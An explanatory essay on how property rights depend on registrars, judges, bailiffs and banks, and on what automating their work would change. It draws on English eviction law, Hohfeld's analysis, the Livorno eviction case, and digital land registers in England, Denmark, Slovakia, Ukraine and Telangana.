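# Property rights when their enforcement is automated

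## What an owner relies on when a right is broken

A property right is a legally recognised claim to use a thing, sell it and keep other people out of it. Lawyers call the claim to own a thing "title" and physical control of it "possession". A landlord has title to a flat while the tenant has possession of it. When someone breaks a property right, an owner with title still needs other people's help to regain control. They record who owns what, decide disputes about it and carry out the decisions. All of this work is called enforcement. Software already does some of it, and AI systems could soon do much more.

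### A flat in England

Suppose someone owns a flat in England, lets it to a tenant and lives elsewhere. The tenant stops paying rent and will not leave. The owner has a spare key and could change the locks while the tenant is out, but that would be a crime, so the owner has to rely on other people to get the flat back. Under the *Protection from Eviction Act 1977*, anyone who unlawfully deprives a residential occupier of their home faces up to two years in prison. So does a landlord who persistently cuts off services the occupier needs, knowing that this is likely to drive the occupier out. A local council in England can instead impose a penalty of up to £40,000.

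The owner first relied on the registrar when they bought the flat and applied to go on the land register. The register entry is the ordinary proof of title, and only the registrar could make it.

The British government's guidance for landlords, *Repossessing your privately rented property after 1 May 2026*, sets out the next steps. Since 1 May 2026, when the Renters' Rights Act 2025 ended "no-fault" evictions, a private landlord has needed a legal reason, called a ground, to end a tenancy. The owner serves a notice that states the ground. For rent arrears, the notice period is four weeks, according to *What the Renters' Rights Act means for possession claims*, by the housing charity Shelter. If the tenant does not leave, the owner applies to the county court and pays £404. Court staff send the papers to the tenant and set a hearing date.

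At the hearing, a judge decides who is in the right, which is called adjudication. If the owner proves a mandatory ground, the judge must order the tenant out. If the ground is discretionary, the judge makes the order only if it is reasonable to do so. On most grounds, an owner who mishandled the tenant's deposit can't get an order until they put that right, usually by returning the money. If the owner wins, the judge may make an outright order, which usually gives the tenant 14 days to leave, or up to six weeks in cases of extreme hardship. The judge may instead suspend the order for as long as the tenant pays the rent and something towards the debt.

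If a tenant ignores a court order to leave a flat, the owner pays another £148 and applies for a warrant, which authorises a bailiff to carry out the eviction. The court gives the tenant at least 14 days' notice of the appointment, and the tenant can use that time to ask a judge for a delay. On the day, the owner waits outside with the keys, and perhaps a locksmith, until the bailiff lets them in. The bailiff has some discretion over how to proceed. An owner in a hurry can ask to move the case to the High Court and pay for its enforcement officers, who can call on the police. A statutory provision headed *Constable's duty to assist enforcement officers* obliges every constable to help when an officer asks, but it doesn't mention the owner.

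If the judge has ordered the tenant to pay the unpaid rent, the owner can ask the court to have the money deducted from the tenant's wages or bank account, or to send bailiffs who may take belongings. This is called seizure, which means taking or freezing assets to enforce a judgment, a debt or an official order. When the money is in a bank, the bank has custody of it, meaning it holds the money for the tenant and normally follows the tenant's instructions. The court can override those instructions, but the owner cannot.

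The owner gives none of these people orders. The judge orders the bailiff to act and the court orders the bank, but the owner applies, pays, fills in forms and waits. These officials do have legal duties, which are a large part of what title is worth. A judge who finds a mandatory ground proved, for example, must grant the order. But if the judge refuses anyway, the owner usually has 21 days to seek an appeal, which means asking another judge. Every duty that protects the owner depends in the end on somebody else who is willing to enforce it. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld and the legal realists who followed him had this in mind when they described property as a set of relations between persons.

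The process is slow even when everyone does their part. Landlords in England and Wales brought 23,635 possession claims between April and June 2026, and county court bailiffs carried out 6,560 repossessions, according to Property Industry Eye's *Landlord possession claims rise 6% as repossessions fall* (2026). The median time from claim to repossession was 27.1 weeks. The gap between the two totals is not a failure rate, because the two sides can still reach an agreement after the court has issued a warrant, and some landlords recover their property without a bailiff, as the Ministry of Justice's *Mortgage and landlord possession statistics* (2024) explains. An owner's wait depends on how many judges and clerks the state pays for. *Eviction cases rise 21% following Renters' Rights Act* (Loc, 2026) reported that new cases had jumped since the reform, and that the president of the Law Society,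 which represents solicitors, thought the courts lacked the resources to handle them.

### Seventeen visits to a flat in Livorno

Delay can last so long that the right is hardly worth having. In *Case of Immobiliare Saffi v. Italy* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights considered a dispute over a flat in Livorno whose tenant refused to leave when the lease ran out. A magistrate ordered the tenant to leave by 30 September 1984. Between November 1985 and January 1996, a bailiff tried seventeen times to recover the flat and failed each time because the owner had no right to police help. A company that had become the owner through a merger during the delay got the flat back in April 1996, after the tenant had died.

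Nobody disputed the title or overturned the magistrate's order. Italy had a chronic housing shortage, so its legislature first suspended non-urgent evictions and then, from 1990, rationed police help with evictions. The prefect, who represents the central government in a province, had to put urgent requests first, such as those from landlords who needed a home for their own family. There were always urgent requests outstanding, so requests from landlords whose only reason was an expired lease never reached the front of the queue.

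The company argued that Italy had in effect expropriated the flat, taking it without consent or full compensation. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because the company had remained free to let or sell the flat. But it found that Italy had violated the company's right of property by placing an excessive burden on it. The company had lacked "any means of compelling the government" to consider its difficulties, and no court had jurisdiction to rule on how the delay affected it. Housing Rights Watch's *Pilot-judgment* page records 140 violations and 160 settlements in Italian cases of this type since 1997.

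So an owner can hold title for a decade without most of the benefits of ownership. The company bringing the case estimated that flats with sitting tenants sold for 30% to 40% less than empty ones. The exact figure is open to question, but such flats almost certainly did sell for less. However, the judges accepted that evicting many tenants at once would have caused serious social tension, and that the state could legitimately spread the evictions out. Officials who let an owner down may be protecting someone else, and an enforcer that did whatever owners asked would have been disastrous for many Italian tenants.

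### What software could take over

English courts have adopted software unevenly. A nine-year court modernisation programme ended in 2025 with only 23% of civil cases digital from end to end, as Legal Futures reported in *MPs demand complete overhaul of “dysfunctional” county courts*. County courts were still shipping paper files around the country. A digital service for possession cases is now being introduced, and its first phase covers social landlords in the areas of four courts, according to the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Draft practice direction for possession proceedings published* (2026). Excello Law's *Possession Claims Are Going Digital* (2026) describes how the service is meant to work. The court sets the first hearing automatically, generally within eight weeks, and the parties cannot negotiate the date. The landlord has to update the arrears within a day of the hearing,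 or the figure in the original claim stands.

Appeals and enforcement remain under the older rules for now. But the committee requires the service to handle claims through to enforcement, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Change is coming to an (online) County Court (probably not) near you* (2026). The article predicts that overworked judges will keep deciding the cases, at least in the near future.

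Software can take part in enforcement to four degrees, and the flat gives an example of each. It can record, as the existing online service does when it stores a landlord's claim and displays its progress. It can recommend, as a program would if it checked the rent account and the notice against the law, then proposed an order for the judge to sign. It can decide, issuing the order without a judge. And it can carry out a decision, as when a bank's computer moves money out of the tenant's account. Software can do one of these without the others; for example, a judge can make the decision and leave a machine to carry it out. Strictly, enforcement is automated when software makes or carries out the decision and no person acts in that particular case. It is close to automated when a busy judge always signs what the software recommends.

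Courts already decide many claims without anyone weighing the merits. If a defendant does not contest a claim for money, the creditor can get a default judgment without involving a judge. The Law Gazette (2026) reported 368,000 civil judgments between April and June 2026, 94% of them by default. This does not mean that software decided them, but a default judgment depends mostly on whether the defendant replied in time, which a computer can check as well as a clerk can.

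The kind of software also matters. A fixed-rule program applies conditions written in advance, and anyone with access to the rules can work out what it will do. An AI system that exercises judgment weighs the facts of a case against a standard that nobody has reduced to a formula. English law on rent arrears contains both sorts of test. The mandatory ground, known as ground 8, requires a set level of arrears, and the tenant must still owe that much at the hearing. If the rent account is agreed, checking this takes only arithmetic. On the discretionary grounds for arrears, the judge must decide whether eviction is reasonable, which requires judgment. Even ground 8 stops being simple once the tenant claims to have paid in cash or never to have received the notice.

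Most software now used in enforcement follows fixed rules, like the kind that sets a hearing date automatically. A few years ago, no machine could do the rest of the work. The AI models of late 2026 can read a tenancy file, compare the two sides' accounts, apply a statute, write out reasons for a decision, and operate other software to carry it out. They may not do this well enough to be trusted with somebody's home, but it is now plausible that a government short of judges would want to try.

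### An illustration: five steps or one system

As a hypothetical example, suppose that recovering a flat takes five steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time, and that the steps fail independently. The chance that all five succeed is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. Of 1,000 owners who go through the process, about 96 would fail to recover their flats, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Suppose one shared system replaces the five steps. It works on 98% of days, and when it is down, it is down for everyone. If 1,000 owners need it each day, the average number of daily failures falls from 96 to 20. The shared system is clearly better on that measure, but all its failures fall on two days in every 100, when none of the 1,000 owners can use it.

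The comparison so far also leaves out second chances. An English owner waiting in the queue for a county court bailiff can try the High Court, and one who loses before a judge can try to appeal. Suppose a second route rescued four out of every five failures at each step. Each step would then succeed 99.6% of the time and the whole chain about 98% of the time, which matches the shared system without its terrible days. An owner who needs the shared system on one of those days has no alternative.

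The weakest assumption here is that failures are independent. People carried out every step of enforcement in Livorno, yet a single rule about police time left 722 landlords without priority. A careful designer could also keep automated systems from failing together by separating them and leaving a way round each one. The illustration supports only the narrower point that a higher average success rate does not show that owners are safer. Their safety also depends on how many owners could be left without enforcement at once, and whether anyone else could then step in.

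The owner of the flat relies on a registrar, a judge, a bailiff and a bank, each of which is, or employs, people who have their own legal duties and whom a court can correct. Several of these people would have to cooperate before anyone could strip the owner of the flat. The owner never had command over them, so automation could not take that away, but it could remove these other protections. A machine that replaced one of them might do whatever its operator tells it, and an AI that exercises judgment might act on whatever it has come to treat as a good reason. Which parts of an owner's position would survive if every helper were a machine controlled by someone else?

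## Property as relations between persons, and what its critics say

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things and reasoned badly as a result. He proposed eight narrower terms, and in a 1917 article he used them to analyse rights that bind everyone. Each term describes one person's legal position towards one other person. The terms therefore help us work out what an owner could lose to a machine, because anyone who uses them has to name the person on whom each of the owner's advantages depends.

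### Eight terms in four pairs

Hohfeld thought formal definitions of such basic ideas were close to useless, so he arranged the terms in pairs and gave examples. Two terms are correlatives if they describe the same relation from each person's side. If a landowner has a claim that a neighbour stay off the land, the neighbour has a duty to the landowner to stay off. Two terms are opposites if having one means lacking the other. Someone with a duty to stay off the land has no privilege of entering it.

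| The owner has | Meaning | The other person has (correlative) | Without it, the owner has (opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The other person owes the owner an act or a restraint | Duty | No-right |
| Privilege | The owner has no duty to the other person to do otherwise | No-right | Duty |
| Power | The owner can change the other person's legal position | Liability | Disability |
| Immunity | The other person cannot change the owner's legal position | Disability | Liability |

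"No-right" is Hohfeld's own coinage for the lack of a claim, since English had no word for it.

Hohfeld held that a privilege to do something doesn't by itself include a claim that others not interfere. Suppose the owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest to eat it if the guest can, but refuse to promise that they won't interfere. The guest now has the privilege of eating the salad and wrongs nobody by doing so. But if one of the owners grips the dish so hard that the guest can't get at the food, that owner doesn't wrong the guest, because the guest never had a claim against interference. Hohfeld thought that whether a privilege should come with such a claim was a question of justice and policy, which couldn't be settled by analysing the word "right".

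The let flat in England shows how the terms divide up ownership. The tenant owes the owner rent, so the owner has a claim to it. During the tenancy, though, the owner has no privilege to enter and so has a duty to stay out, except on agreed occasions such as inspections. The tenant holds the claim that strangers stay out. The owner keeps the power to sell the flat, and after a sale the tenant will owe rent to a buyer they did not choose. Being subject to this change is a liability in Hohfeld's sense, but such a liability need not be a burden. He pointed out that when someone abandons a watch, everyone else gains the power to become its owner by picking it up, whether they want that power or not.

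The owner also has an immunity against most people, since nothing that a neighbour or the tenant signs can transfer the title. Hohfeld's example of an exception was a sheriff whom a court has authorised to sell a debtor's property. The debtor has a liability towards that sheriff. The Oxford jurist Tony Honoré counted this exposure to creditors among the standard ingredients of ownership, along with the rights to possess, use and manage a thing. The Ames Foundation's *Class Outline* for Harvard students includes his list. An owner whose assets no creditor could reach would therefore have more than ordinary ownership.

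Before the owner applies to the court, no judge has any duty concerning the flat. Hohfeld analysed innkeepers in the same way. He argued that an innkeeper has only a liability until a traveller asks for a room and offers to pay, whereas other writers had said that the innkeeper has a standing duty to serve the public. By asking and offering to pay, the traveller exercises a power to create the duty. An owner who applies and proves a mandatory ground puts the judge under a duty in much the same way. The warrant then gives the bailiff a privilege the owner never had, to put the tenant out. So the owner's protection against a tenant who won't leave consists mostly of powers to place one official after another under a duty.

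### A right against everyone

A right is in personam if it binds particular people, as a landlord's right to collect rent from a tenant does, and in rem if it binds everyone, as an owner's right against trespassers does. Every relation in Hohfeld's scheme joins exactly two people, so he divided a right against the whole world into separate claims, one against each other person. In a world of four people, A's right that nobody else enter A's land becomes three claims, against B, C and D, each with a matching duty. With *n* people there are *n* − 1 claims and *n* − 1 duties. Hohfeld called a right of this kind "multital".

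As Sreenivasan (2024) points out in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, he could have kept a single claim and multiplied only the duties, but then the relation would have had one person at one end and many people at the other. Separating the duties makes sense because B can trespass without C having done anything wrong, and A can invite C in without releasing B from the duty to stay out. But it gives an odd account of sales. If A sells the land to Z, no right moves from A to Z. Instead, all of A's claims cease to exist and Z gets new ones, including one against A.

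Sreenivasan also clarifies what "everyone" means. Each new person automatically acquires the duty to keep off other people's land, whereas a contract that happened to bind every living person would not bind anyone born later.

To enforce a right against the world, an owner still has to sue somebody in particular. Holmes, then chief justice of Massachusetts, made this point in a 1900 land registration case quoted in *Back to Bundles* (2014): "All proceedings, like all rights, are really against persons."

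### Where force comes in

Hohfeld's scheme does not address whether people will actually do their duties, a question other writers treated as central. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, called security "entirely the work of the laws". He thought that property is an expectation of being able to keep and use a thing, and that only law can make this expectation firm. Without law, a hunter who kills a deer can hope to keep it only as long as he stays awake and stronger than his rivals. Bentham therefore held that property begins and ends with law. He also anticipated Hohfeld's pairing of claims with duties, since he held that a legislator cannot create a right for one person without imposing an obligation on another.

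In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes told an audience at Boston University's law school to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who wants to stay out of prison but doesn't care about morality, and who therefore wants to know what judges will do. By "the law", Holmes said, he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", and nothing more pretentious. The flat in Livorno shows that even a bad man also needs to predict what the police will do. A tenant there who had predicted only the magistrate's order would have packed, but the tenant who stayed made a better prediction by taking the police into account.

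In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American economist and lawyer Robert Hale examined how the enforcement of property rights affects people who own little. Other people have a duty to keep off an owner's things, and the owner can demand something in return for lifting it. For a bag of peanuts, the owner may ask five cents. Somebody with no land or tools needs some owner's permission to earn a living, and may have to do years of unpleasant work at low pay to get it. Because officials enforce the duty, Hale described the owner's bargaining strength as coercion backed by the state, though he did not think that calling it coercion was enough to condemn it.

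Roman lawyers separated *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a ruler's command over people. In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), the philosopher Morris Cohen argued that dominium over things that other people need is also a kind of imperium over those people, since someone who can refuse others a home, for example, can get them to do what he wants.

Tenants pay distant landlords partly because of what court officials would eventually do to them if they didn't. Even a landlord who waits in a queue and commands nobody therefore has real power over tenants, and that power comes from the officials. Hale and Cohen's accounts fit this landlord too, though they may seem to describe a different kind of owner.

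Many historians and philosophers have placed Hohfeld among the legal realists, who explained law by what officials do. Frydrych (2018), in *Hohfeld vs. the Legal Realists*, argues that this is a mistake and that Hohfeld's terms involve no theory of what really drives judges' decisions. This seems right, since Hohfeld analysed legal relations and treated the sheriff's power as one more of them, not as the source of the others. In his terms, the owner in Livorno still had an intact claim against the tenant on each of the bailiff's seventeen failed visits.

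Some legal rights can't be enforced in court. In England, a creditor who waits too long to sue on an ordinary contract loses the remedy, but the debt survives, and a debtor who pays it anyway can't demand the money back. Frydrych (2015), in *The Architecture of Rights*, treats wholly unenforceable legal rights as "imperfect", meaning real but defective. The description also suits property, since a title that no official will act on is still a title, though few people would pay much for it.

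### Hart's objection

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a theory of law as prediction can't explain how judges decide cases. A solicitor can predict a judge's decision, but the judge needs reasons for making it. A judge who orders a tenant out treats the statute as a reason for the order, and would criticise a colleague who ignored it. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. He illustrated it with an observer who has noticed that traffic usually stops when a light turns red. The observer treats the red light as a sign that people will stop, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and an account of their behaviour that omits this misses what a rule is. Hart also wondered why Holmes gave so much attention to the bad man, when plenty of people want to know what the law requires so that they can do it.

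Holmes's defenders have a decent reply, though it concedes part of the objection. He was speaking to students who would advise clients, and clients want predictions. *Holmes on Law and Morality*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, presents the bad man as a heuristic for telling law apart from morality. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, thinks that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his more moderate conclusions. A moderate Holmes can agree with Hart about judges, and in fact needs Hart to be right. A solicitor can tell the owner of the flat what will happen under ground 8 only because judges treat it as binding, even when they dislike the landlord.

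This objection matters for machines because a fixed-rule program runs without accepting or rejecting the statute. Whether it keeps applying the statute depends on whether the people who can rewrite it regard the statute as binding on them. Hart pointed out that in many games the scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer still has a scoring rule to apply and can get it wrong. If the players agreed that the score was whatever the scorer announced, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Similarly, an owner whose case depends on a program, with no appeal from its output, has to hope that the people who maintain it still think they have a rule to apply.

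### A bundle of rights or a right to a thing

Hohfeld's analysis encouraged American lawyers to think of property as a bundle of rights that an owner can keep together or hand out separately. The phrase is older than his articles, and *Back to Bundles* traces it to an 1888 treatise on eminent domain, the state's power to take private land.

The legal philosopher James Penner thinks Hohfeld's analysis gets ordinary duties wrong. In *The Idea of Property in Law* (1997), he pictured someone walking through a car park. The walker knows not to interfere with the cars, despite not knowing who owns them, and has nothing new to learn if one changes hands. On Hohfeld's account, a duty to the new owner has replaced the walker's duty to the old one. Penner prefers a single norm that tells people not to trespass on property that isn't their own. To follow it, a person needs to know the norm, that things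 of this kind usually have owners, and that this one isn't theirs. In later work, Penner objected that Hohfeld's version would require people to know who every owner is and what each of them owns.

Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, two American property scholars, developed an economic version of the objection. People can respect the property of millions of strangers with little effort because they only have to recognise a thing and keep off it. Customised rights make this harder. In *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), Merrill and Smith imagined the owner of a watch who sells somebody the right to use it on Mondays. If courts recognised such a right as property, anyone buying any watch would have to check whether someone else had the right to use it on Mondays. One unusual bargain would create extra work for people who had no part in it. Merrill and Smith think this helps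 to explain why courts enforce almost any kind of contract but recognise only a short list of property rights.

Penner's complaint about knowledge is the easier one to answer. Sreenivasan imagines a hiker who learns by phone that an old landowner is dying, and then the phone goes dead. By evening the land belongs either to the old man or to his daughter. The hiker can't tell which, but still knows not to walk on it. Likewise, someone carrying an anvil over a bridge doesn't know who is passing underneath but knows not to drop it. For readers who are still worried, Sreenivasan adds a rule of inference to Hohfeld's scheme: if an owner has a property claim against one person, the owner has the same claim against any other person. Anyone who knows this rule and knows that the land belongs to someone else can work out their duty without knowing who the owner is.

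The argument from costs is harder to dismiss, and Merrill and Smith are probably right that people need rules they can follow by looking at a thing. That need gives judges and legislators a reason to keep property rights simple, but it doesn't show that the rights connect owners to things instead of to people. Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, faults Hohfeld for not appreciating how useful the category of rights in rem is. Green (2018), reviewing Newman's argument in *Hohfeld and Property*, thinks Hohfeld can accept that the category is useful and still insist that the rights always hold between individuals. *Back to Bundles* compares the bundle theorist with a physicist who believes ordinary objects are arrangements of particles and still talks about them as ordinary objects.

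Baron (2014), in *Rescuing the Bundle-of-Rights Metaphor in Property Law*, defends the metaphor as a useful tool for lawyers. She reports three fears among its critics: that judges will combine rights arbitrarily, that academics use the idea to sneer at how ordinary people talk about owning things, and that reformers use it to make way for more regulation. Baron considers all three caricatures. She argues that listing the relations one by one forces people to state who gets what and to admit that they are choosing. The list will also show whether simple rights to things produce good results in ordinary cases, and she thinks it is better to know if they don't. Her test cases are electronic health records and commercial databases, whose value comes from several contributors. She expects rights in them to look more like bundles than neat packages.

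For a study of enforcement, Baron's position is stronger, because someone who knows only that a driver owns a car doesn't know who else can stop the engine.

### Property without the state

Another difficulty for Bentham's claim that property ends where law ends is that people often leave one another's things alone when no official is nearby. David Hume explained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) how this could begin without a government or even a promise. Each person finds it worthwhile to leave others in possession of their goods, provided the others do the same, just as two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke. The rule about possession slowly gains strength as people learn how breaking it harms them.

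In *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), the American law professor Robert Ellickson described how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. The legal rule about who paid for the damage differed between parts of the county, but the neighbours mostly ignored it. They expected owners to control their animals, and kept rough mental accounts of damage and favours. They punished repeat offenders with gossip and sometimes with threats against the cattle, but hardly ever sued.

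If Bentham meant that nobody can hold anything securely without a state, Shasta County is good evidence that he was wrong. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that property consists of relations between persons, since a convention among neighbours is itself such a relation. Hume thought conventions had limits. He observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand can't, because each will try to leave the work to the others, and he gave this as a reason for having governments. Ellickson's ranchers expected to live beside one another for years and could retaliate when wronged. A landlord in another city and a tenant who is about to move away have no such lasting relationship. The ranchers also had legal titles to their land, so they didn't have to settle who owned the grass before dealing with a stray cow.

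Hart thought that a legal system also rests on convention, a shared practice among its officials of treating certain sources, such as Acts of Parliament, as binding. A statute can't create that practice, because a statute ordering officials to obey statutes would be useless unless they already did. When a government replaces officials with software, it also removes some of the people who kept the practice going.

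### From "must not" to "cannot"

Hohfeld warned that lawyers had borrowed the word "power" from the physical world. He separated an owner's legal power to sell from the physical power to do what a sale requires, and both from the privilege of selling. Suppose a landowner has promised Y not to sell to Z. Selling to Z would breach a duty to Y, but that alone would not make the sale ineffective. The landowner has both the legal and the physical power to sell, and lacks only the privilege as against Y.

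Suppose that a program carries out all transfers of land and that its designers have blocked any sale to Z. The landowner still owes Y the same duty but can no longer break it. This protects Y better, but it also prevents the landowner from selling anyway and compensating Y, or from selling first and arguing later that the promise was never valid.

A tenant loses more from this change. Today a tenant with a duty to leave can stay and make the owner prove the case, and some tenants turn out to have paid the rent. If an electronic lock stops accepting the tenant's code on the day the notice expires, the tenant has to start the lawsuit, and has to do so while locked out. Hohfeld's term "disability" fits this situation badly, because he meant a legal inability, such as a neighbour's inability to transfer the flat by signing a paper. The locked-out tenant may still have every legal privilege of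 going in.

Automation also shifts the power to exclude people. A bailiff needs a warrant to put someone out, while the administrator of an electronic lock needs only a password. An administrator who locks out the rightful occupier without authority doesn't change any legal relations. Unlike the guest in the salad example, who had no claim against the person holding the dish, the occupier still has a claim, but needs to find another enforcer who is willing and technically able to open the door. If only the administrator has the password, the practical value of that claim depends largely on whether the administrator will obey a court.

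Automation also weakens the case for simple, standard rights. The owner of an electronic lock with a list of permitted users can admit one person and exclude another with almost no effort, which comes close to enforcing each of Hohfeld's many relations separately. Software could record a right to use a watch on Mondays just as easily. Buyers would still have to check the record, but their own software could do it for them. Merrill and Smith's argument would then be much weaker, and owners might divide their rights far more finely than they do now. Each division would be an entry in a list that someone else maintains, like the land register, where changing an entry can change who owns the land.

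## Land registers kept by software

Most American states and France keep registers of deeds, which hold public evidence of who owns land. An official files the deed by which A sold land to B, but does not guarantee that A owned it. Before buying from B, a careful buyer has someone check the earlier deeds, and in America usually also insures against flaws the search missed. If a deed in the chain was forged, it transferred nothing, and the true owner generally keeps the land.

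In a register of title, the entry itself makes somebody the owner. The politician Robert Torrens introduced this design in South Australia in 1858 so that buyers would not have to search through old deeds, and registers of this type are still named after him. But an innocent owner can lose land through a wrongful entry. In the New Zealand case *Frazer v Walker* (1967), a woman forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of the house they owned together. The lenders registered the mortgage, and when nobody repaid the loan, they sold the house to a buyer who did not know about the forgery. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that the buyer owned the house.

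In Hohfeld's terms, a clerk in a deeds office has no power over title. If the clerk loses a deed, ownership becomes harder to prove but doesn't change. A registrar of title does have that power, and every registered owner has the corresponding liability. So the more conclusive an entry is, the more an owner depends on whoever can write to the register. The owner also has a greater need for compensation, since the land may never be recovered, and for evidence from outside the register, since a wrong entry doesn't help prove the error.

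The register of title in England and Wales allows more room for correction than the New Zealand register gave the husband. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) calls it the "definitive and guaranteed record" of ownership. It contains more than 27 million titles, covering property worth nearly £9 trillion.

### From application to guarantee

When the owner of the let flat sells it, somebody first has to establish that the seller is the owner, and private conveyancers do most of that work. Since August 2025, HM Land Registry has also accepted deeds with a "qualified electronic signature". A company checks the signatory's identity beforehand, using methods such as facial recognition, and nobody has to witness the signature. Under Danish rules, published in the official gazette, Lovtidende, the land registration court checks each digital signature and whose it is. The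 court can't register a document if a signature that the law requires fails the check.

The buyer's conveyancer then submits the application. Software checks that it is complete and that key details match the registry's records. A caseworker or, in simple cases, a program checks whether the documents justify the change. In a typical year the registry sends about 800,000 requests for missing or corrected information. Other people can object, and a tribunal decides any objection the parties cannot settle. Owners can sign up for a free alert that tells them as soon as someone applies to change their entry.

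If the application passes, the registry makes the entry. The law protects the buyer's interest from the day the application arrives, which matters because the slowest applications can wait nine months or more.

Under the guarantee in the Land Registration Act 2002, the person whom the registry enters as owner gets legal title even if the transfer was forged. The registrar or a court can then correct the mistake. A correction that harms the current registered owner's title is called rectification, and it is hard to obtain against an owner who is in possession. That owner normally keeps the land unless they consent to the correction, they helped cause the mistake by fraud or carelessness, or it would be unjust to leave the register as it is.

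An innocent party who loses out can claim compensation, called an indemnity, from HM Land Registry, which can try to recover the money from the fraudster. But someone who doesn't get the land back can claim no more for it than its value on the date of the mistake, plus interest. That may not be enough to buy a similar flat if prices have been rising for twenty years since then.

### How much software decides

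HM Land Registry already lets software decide some applications without a caseworker. Its *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) gives the removal of a dead owner's name as an example. The registry has since added the severance of joint tenancies, which is easy for a computer to record but can change who gets a dead owner's share. If one of two joint tenants dies, the other takes the whole property. After severance, the dead owner's share goes to their heirs instead.

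HM Land Registry has automated its work more slowly than it hoped. According to its *Making our services more efficient* (2022), software then handled 29% of applications to change the register. The registry expected to reach as much as 70% by March 2025, as Legal Futures reported in *Up to 70% of land register updates to be automated by 2025*. But in 2025/26 software handled 23% of applications to update or create titles, according to *Land Registry* (Taylor, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. That is far below 70%, though the share hasn't necessarily fallen since 2022, because the 29% and 23% figures may not count exactly the same applications.

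As its next big step, HM Land Registry (2026) plans to automate residential mortgages during 2026/27 while leaving complex cases to caseworkers. The registry mostly uses AI to help its staff. One tool finds answers in its practice guidance, and another extracts information from scanned council records.

Denmark has gone much further, moving land registration from 82 local courts into a single one, which went digital in September 2009. Bastholm and Andersen (2017) explain in *Danish digital land registration* that a buyer has to register because the previous owner could otherwise sell or mortgage the property again. After the running-in period, about 40% of cases still needed a caseworker and a backlog had built up, according to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament. From January to August 2025, software handled between 86% and 89% of filings each month, according to statistics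 from Tinglysningsretten (2025), the land registration court.

Title documents made up only about 8% of the filings, while mortgages and other security for loans accounted for more than half, and the total also included wills, so the overall figure doesn't mean that software approves almost nine in ten Danish house sales. The Danish Court of Land Registration's *Digitalisation of Justice* (2021) also asked whether automation and standardisation exclude legal review. Automation can still include some legal review, since many legal requirements are easy to check by rule. For example, a program can confirm that the registered owner signed, but not whether a relative bullied her into signing. A caseworker looking at the same documents probably couldn't tell either.

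Faster registration can also remove a safeguard. An owner who gets an alert about a forged transfer can object while the application sits in a queue, but not if software registers it within minutes. In one English case, a report to the registry's fraud line led staff to a group of linked people and companies, and the staff cancelled 29 fraudulent applications across London and the South East. The principal offender got ten years in prison. If software registered sales within minutes, the registry would need a deliberate pause or much better identity checks to stop such fraud in time.

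### Cyberattacks in Slovakia and Ukraine

The Supreme Audit Office's *Land registry deposits delayed* explains that property rights in Slovakia arise, change and end through registration. On 5 January 2025, a ransomware attack, in which intruders lock up data and demand payment, hit the country's only register of real estate. CEE Legal Matters' *Ransomware Attack on Slovakia's Real Estate Register Causes Nationwide Outage* (2025) reported that all the register's services were unavailable and all its offices were closed. Nine days after the attack, the heads of the land registry and the national security bureau met opposition politicians but could not say when the data would be restored, according to TASR's *Opposition*.

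Accounts of the backups conflict. Property Forum's *Slovak real estate cadastre malfunctions after cyber attack* cites a Slovak news site that said the registry lacked the comprehensive backups needed for a quick recovery. The politicians said that it had four backups, that the attackers had compromised only one, and that officials could compare them. If so, besides replacing lost data, officials could use the backups to detect an entry that an intruder had quietly changed, provided one of the copies was older than the change. State auditors had pointed out major deficiencies in the registry's information system in 2019.

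Russia attacked Ukraine's state registers on 19 December 2024, putting the property register out of action for about a month. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) says that without the register it was impossible to buy, sell or take a long lease of real estate. Three days into the outage, a deputy minister expected full restoration within two weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks* (2024). The justice ministry announced full restoration on 20 January 2025.

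Babel's *All state registries have resumed operations after the Russian cyberattack* reports that notaries and registrars still had only limited access to the property register. The ministry was still adding encumbrances, such as restrictions that enforcement officers place on a debtor's property. Presumably it wanted to stop debtors from selling before those restrictions appeared in the register.

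Notaries had continued some legal work outside the damaged systems, and their own records made it possible to add that work to the registers later. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack* reported that when the registers of wills and powers of attorney came back, the ministry said notaries' acts during the outage would be entered within five working days.

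The justice ministry runs about 60 databases, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. 112.ua's *Ministry of Justice restored the operation of state registers* lists the automated system for enforcement proceedings among those back in service. So the attack disrupted the record of who owned property and a system for collecting debts at the same time, much as a failure of the shared system in the flat illustration would stop every step at once.

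### Telangana's Dharani portal

Slovak and Ukrainian officials were trying to recover records they broadly trusted, whereas people in Telangana, a state in southern India, disputed whether the records had been right in the first place. The state government launched Dharani, an online portal for agricultural land records, in October 2020. Indian law generally treats such records as evidence of title, not title itself. In practice, a farmer whose land was missing from the portal could have great difficulty selling it, so an entry had much of the force of a Torrens entry, but title was not guaranteed.

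The People's Archive of Rural India interviewed Gaddamidi Rajeshwari, who bought land in 2018 and had the title deed. Five years later she still had no passbook, the official document that names the owner and describes the land. The portal's launch had raised her hopes but hadn't solved her problem.

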